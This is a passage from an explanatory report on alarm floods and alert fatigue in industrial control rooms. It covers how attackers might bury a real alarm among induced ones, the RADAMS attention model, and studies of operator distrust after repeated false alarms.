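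Sorting helps a great deal if the attacker does not know how it works. Suppose a program has a 90% chance of marking the real alarm as urgent, and also marks one of the nine ordinary false alarms and five of the 50 induced ones. When it marks the real alarm, there are seven urgent alarms and the operator can check six of them. The overall chance of checking the real one is:

0.9 × 6 ÷ 7 = 77%

The program has to use some features of an alarm to decide whether it is urgent, such as the size of the residual or the equipment involved. If the attacker can copy those features, more of the induced alarms go into the urgent pile:

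| Situation | Urgent alarms, including the real one | Chance of checking the real alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, sorted | 2 | 96% |
| 5 of 50 induced alarms look urgent | 7 | 77% |
| 25 of 50 look urgent | 27 | 20% |
| All 50 look urgent | 52 | 10% |

In the last row, sorting does no better than picking at random. It could do worse if the attacker also controls how the real event looks. If the program marks every induced alarm as urgent and the real one as routine, the operator will never reach the real one. With random checks, the chance of reaching it stays at 10% whatever the attacker does. A plant could compromise by reserving a few checks for alarms at the bottom of the list.

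Sorting alarms by whether independent instruments agree should be harder to defeat than sorting them by how unusual one reading is, because the attacker has to falsify more readings, as with trips. A program could also group similar alarms, so that an operator can check 50 alarms from one sensor at once. But a real alarm from that sensor would also be in the group, and the operator might dismiss it with the rest.

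### A model of feints and attention

In the example, the operator always finishes one check before starting the next, but real operators hear new alarms while they are still working on an old one. Huang and Zhu (2022), in *RADAMS*, modeled this situation mathematically for security staff at industrial plants. In the attack they call "informational denial of service", the attacker launches many low-effort feints to raise alerts and hides a few serious attacks among them. In one of their examples, repeated logins with a wrong password keep the staff busy while the attacker slowly changes the temperature of a nuclear reactor.

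A feint alert works like a false alarm because it draws attention to something that needs no urgent response. It is not always strictly false, since somebody may really have tried to log in.

Each attack in the model is either a feint or real, and targets either a computer or the physical process. The type and target of one attack influence those of the next, and the time between attacks is random. In the main simulation, the average gap ranged from six seconds, when a real attack followed a feint, to 15 seconds, when one feint followed another. These gaps correspond to 40 to 100 alerts in ten minutes, or four to ten times the rate at which an alarm flood begins in a control room.

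Every attack raises one alert, which an automatic system labels with its source (the computers or the process) and its criticality (low or high). In the simulations, the source label is correct, but the criticality rating is unreliable. A high rating makes a real attack more likely but doesn't confirm one.

Each new alert that arrives during an inspection adds to the operator's stress, which changes the operator's efficiency, a number between 0 and 1. Huang and Zhu take this relationship from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a psychological rule that people perform best under moderate stress. They weight inspection time by efficiency, so ten seconds at full efficiency and ten more at half count as 15 seconds.

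Real attacks take an average of 15 or 20 seconds to inspect, depending on the criticality rating, while feints take six or eight. The operator may finish the inspection, leave it to look at a newer alert, or keep going while new alerts join a queue. An operator who finishes either dismisses the alert as a feint or passes it to a senior analyst. An operator who still can't tell whether the attack is real puts the alert back in the queue.

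### Hiding some alerts to protect attention

Huang and Zhu propose a defence, RADAMS, that is meant to keep new alerts from interrupting the operator's current inspection. When the operator opens an alert, the software makes up to three of the next ones less noticeable, for example by removing the sound or using a pale colour. These less noticeable alerts cause no extra stress, but the operator is less likely to look at them.

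The benefit is easiest to calculate for an operator who always drops the current alert when a noticeable one arrives. Let x be the time an inspection needs divided by the average gap between alerts, and let m be the number of alerts the software hides. If alerts arrive at random, the chance of finishing is:

e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + … + x^m/m!)

If an inspection takes 20 seconds and an alert arrives every ten seconds on average, x is 2. The table's last column divides the chance of finishing by the number of alerts that arrive for each one inspected. This calculation assumes that every alert needs 20 seconds and that the operator can always reach a decision in that time.

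| Alerts hidden | Chance of finishing an inspection | Share of all alerts fully inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 41% | 20% |
| 2 | 68% | 23% |
| 3 | 86% | 21% |

Hiding alerts makes each inspection much more likely to succeed, but the operator still misses more than three-quarters of them. Hiding a third alert lowers the total slightly, because the operator then spends more time on inspections that would have finished anyway.

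The chance of finishing depends only on x, a result Huang and Zhu call the "product principle of attention". Doubling the number of alerts therefore has the same effect as doubling the time each one takes. An attacker who cannot send more alerts can try to make each one harder to diagnose.

The operator in the table faces 360 alerts an hour and needs 20 seconds for each. By this principle, 12 process alarms an hour would put the same pressure on a control room operator if each took ten minutes to handle. That is two alarms every ten minutes, well below the official definition of a flood. An experienced operator can resist this pressure by finishing the current problem before turning to the next, but the calculation assumes an operator who never does so.

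### What the simulations found

In the full simulation, RADAMS learned by trial and error how many alerts to hide after each kind of label. It tried to minimize a cost in dollars. Dismissing a feint earned $80, catching a real attack on the process earned $500, and catching one on the computers earned $100. Every alert that the operator skipped or left unfinished cost $300. The best strategy was to hide three alerts, the maximum allowed, whatever the label. These are the expected costs over the long run, with later costs counting for less:

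| Label of the alert under inspection | Without RADAMS | With RADAMS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process, low criticality | $1,377 | $1,153 | 16% |
| Process, high criticality | $1,527 | $1,221 | 20% |
| Computers, low criticality | $1,378 | $1,154 | 16% |
| Computers, high criticality | $1,620 | $1,358 | 16% |

A reduction of 16 to 20% is useful but leaves most of the harm in place. The size of the reduction also depends on how easily the operator loses concentration. When the simulated operator could tolerate two interruptions without slowing down, the saving fell from around $200 to around $50.

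Huang and Zhu also gave the attacker a budget of $270 a day and set the price of a real attack at four cents. When a feint cost a tenth as much, the attacker did best by sending as many feints as possible. Once feints made up more than 80% of the attacks, RADAMS brought no benefit. When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, the most harmful mixture was about half feints and half real attacks.

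The difference comes from how many feints the budget can buy. At 0.4 cents each, $270 buys 67,500 feints, or one every 1.3 seconds all day, but at two cents each it buys only 13,500. The assumed price of a real attack seems too low for a plant, though, given how long the Triton group needed to reach a safety workstation. If real attacks are so much more expensive than feints, the attacker would do best with a flood made almost entirely of feints, the case in which RADAMS helps least.

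No people took part in these simulations, and the original experiments behind the Yerkes–Dodson law, in 1908, used mice. The simulation also left out the law's rising half, so its operator starts at full efficiency and only gets worse as alerts arrive. The inspection times come from earlier research on handling security alerts, and the costs are estimates based on analysts' salaries and likely losses. The price of an attack and the speed at which attention declines are assumptions.

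The simulated operator is unrealistically strong in two other ways. Any decision the operator reaches is correct, so the operator never dismisses a real attack as a feint. The stress calculation also resets with each inspection, so past feints, however many, never make the operator less willing to believe the next alert. The paper describes its subject as alert fatigue, but the model covers only overload.

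### Distrust after many false alarms

Overload should ease when the flood stops, but distrust can remain, so an operator who has time to check an alarm may still assume it is false. Patton and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2001. An attacker can hide an intrusion among many false alerts, or repeat one harmless activity until the administrator learns to dismiss it, then use that activity for a real attack.

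In 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and cut off gas supplies to much of the state of Victoria. Operators there had become used to running equipment while alarms were active. They routinely ignored the alarms because trouble rarely followed, even though the alarms were often correct. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that if alarms are frequent even when a plant is stable, operators will stop believing any of them and begin to ignore them.

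Laboratory experiments support this. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding task while alarms sounded, and varied the share of alarms that were true between 25% and 75%. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to that share, answering about a quarter of the alarms when they believed a quarter were true. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms, with no further evidence about which are real, will miss about three-quarters of the real ones. The experiment did not test a precision as low as 2%, but if the pattern continued that far, an operator would ignore nearly every alarm.

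Hospitals offer better evidence from working professionals, because bedside monitors produce many needless alarms. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Between 87% and 99% of the alarms, depending on the ward, needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when more of these needless alarms had sounded in the previous two hours.

In a larger 2017 study, the same group filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. With each hour of a shift, the nurses took about 15% longer to respond. But they responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in just over a minute, compared with about ten minutes for other alarms. They were evidently still sorting alarms by urgency, so an attacker who could imitate the most urgent ones would get a quick response at first.

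These studies cannot fully separate overload from distrust. A nurse may be slow because of other work, tiredness or a belief that the alarm is false. Nurses responded about twice as fast if the same child had already had an alarm that needed action, which suggests that belief matters. But the child was probably also sicker, which would be a good reason to hurry even without any change in trust.

Air traffic controllers seem to have resisted the effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at five US control centres. Nearly half the warnings were false, but controllers at the centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore real ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and often notice a conflict before the warning. A plant crew with clear displays might do equally well, but the Milford Haven operators had no good overview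 of the plant.

### Security analysts

A learned detector's alarms may go to security analysts instead of process operators. Layman and Roden (2023) asked participants to classify simulated intrusion alerts as true or false. False alerts made up 50% of the total for one group and 86% for the other. The 86% group took 40% longer, and its precision was 47% lower. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real intrusions they found.

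The fall in precision could come from base rates even if the analysts' judgement didn't change. If an analyst accepts 80% of real alerts and 20% of false ones, precision is 80% when half the alerts are real but only 39% when 14% are. The extra time is a clearer harm, because a slower analyst has less time for the next alert.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Many of the alerts that the practitioners called false were correct reports of unusual but legitimate activity, such as an administrator's maintenance. More accurate detection would not remove these alerts, because the analyst needs to know why the activity happened. An attacker could therefore copy legitimate maintenance and leave analysts to work out whether anyone had authorized it.

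None of these studies included an opponent trying to cause false alarms. Their participants could learn how reliable the alarms were and adjust, which is sensible when that reliability stays the same, but an attacker can change it. After weeks of false alarms, the crew would be right to distrust the detector until the day the attacker tampered with the process.

Overload and distrust also need different remedies. Extra staff or fewer interruptions help during a flood, but a larger crew will ignore the same alarms if it no longer trusts the detector. Showing the evidence behind each alarm can restore some trust, but operators need time to read it, and at Milford Haven they had less than five seconds per alarm.
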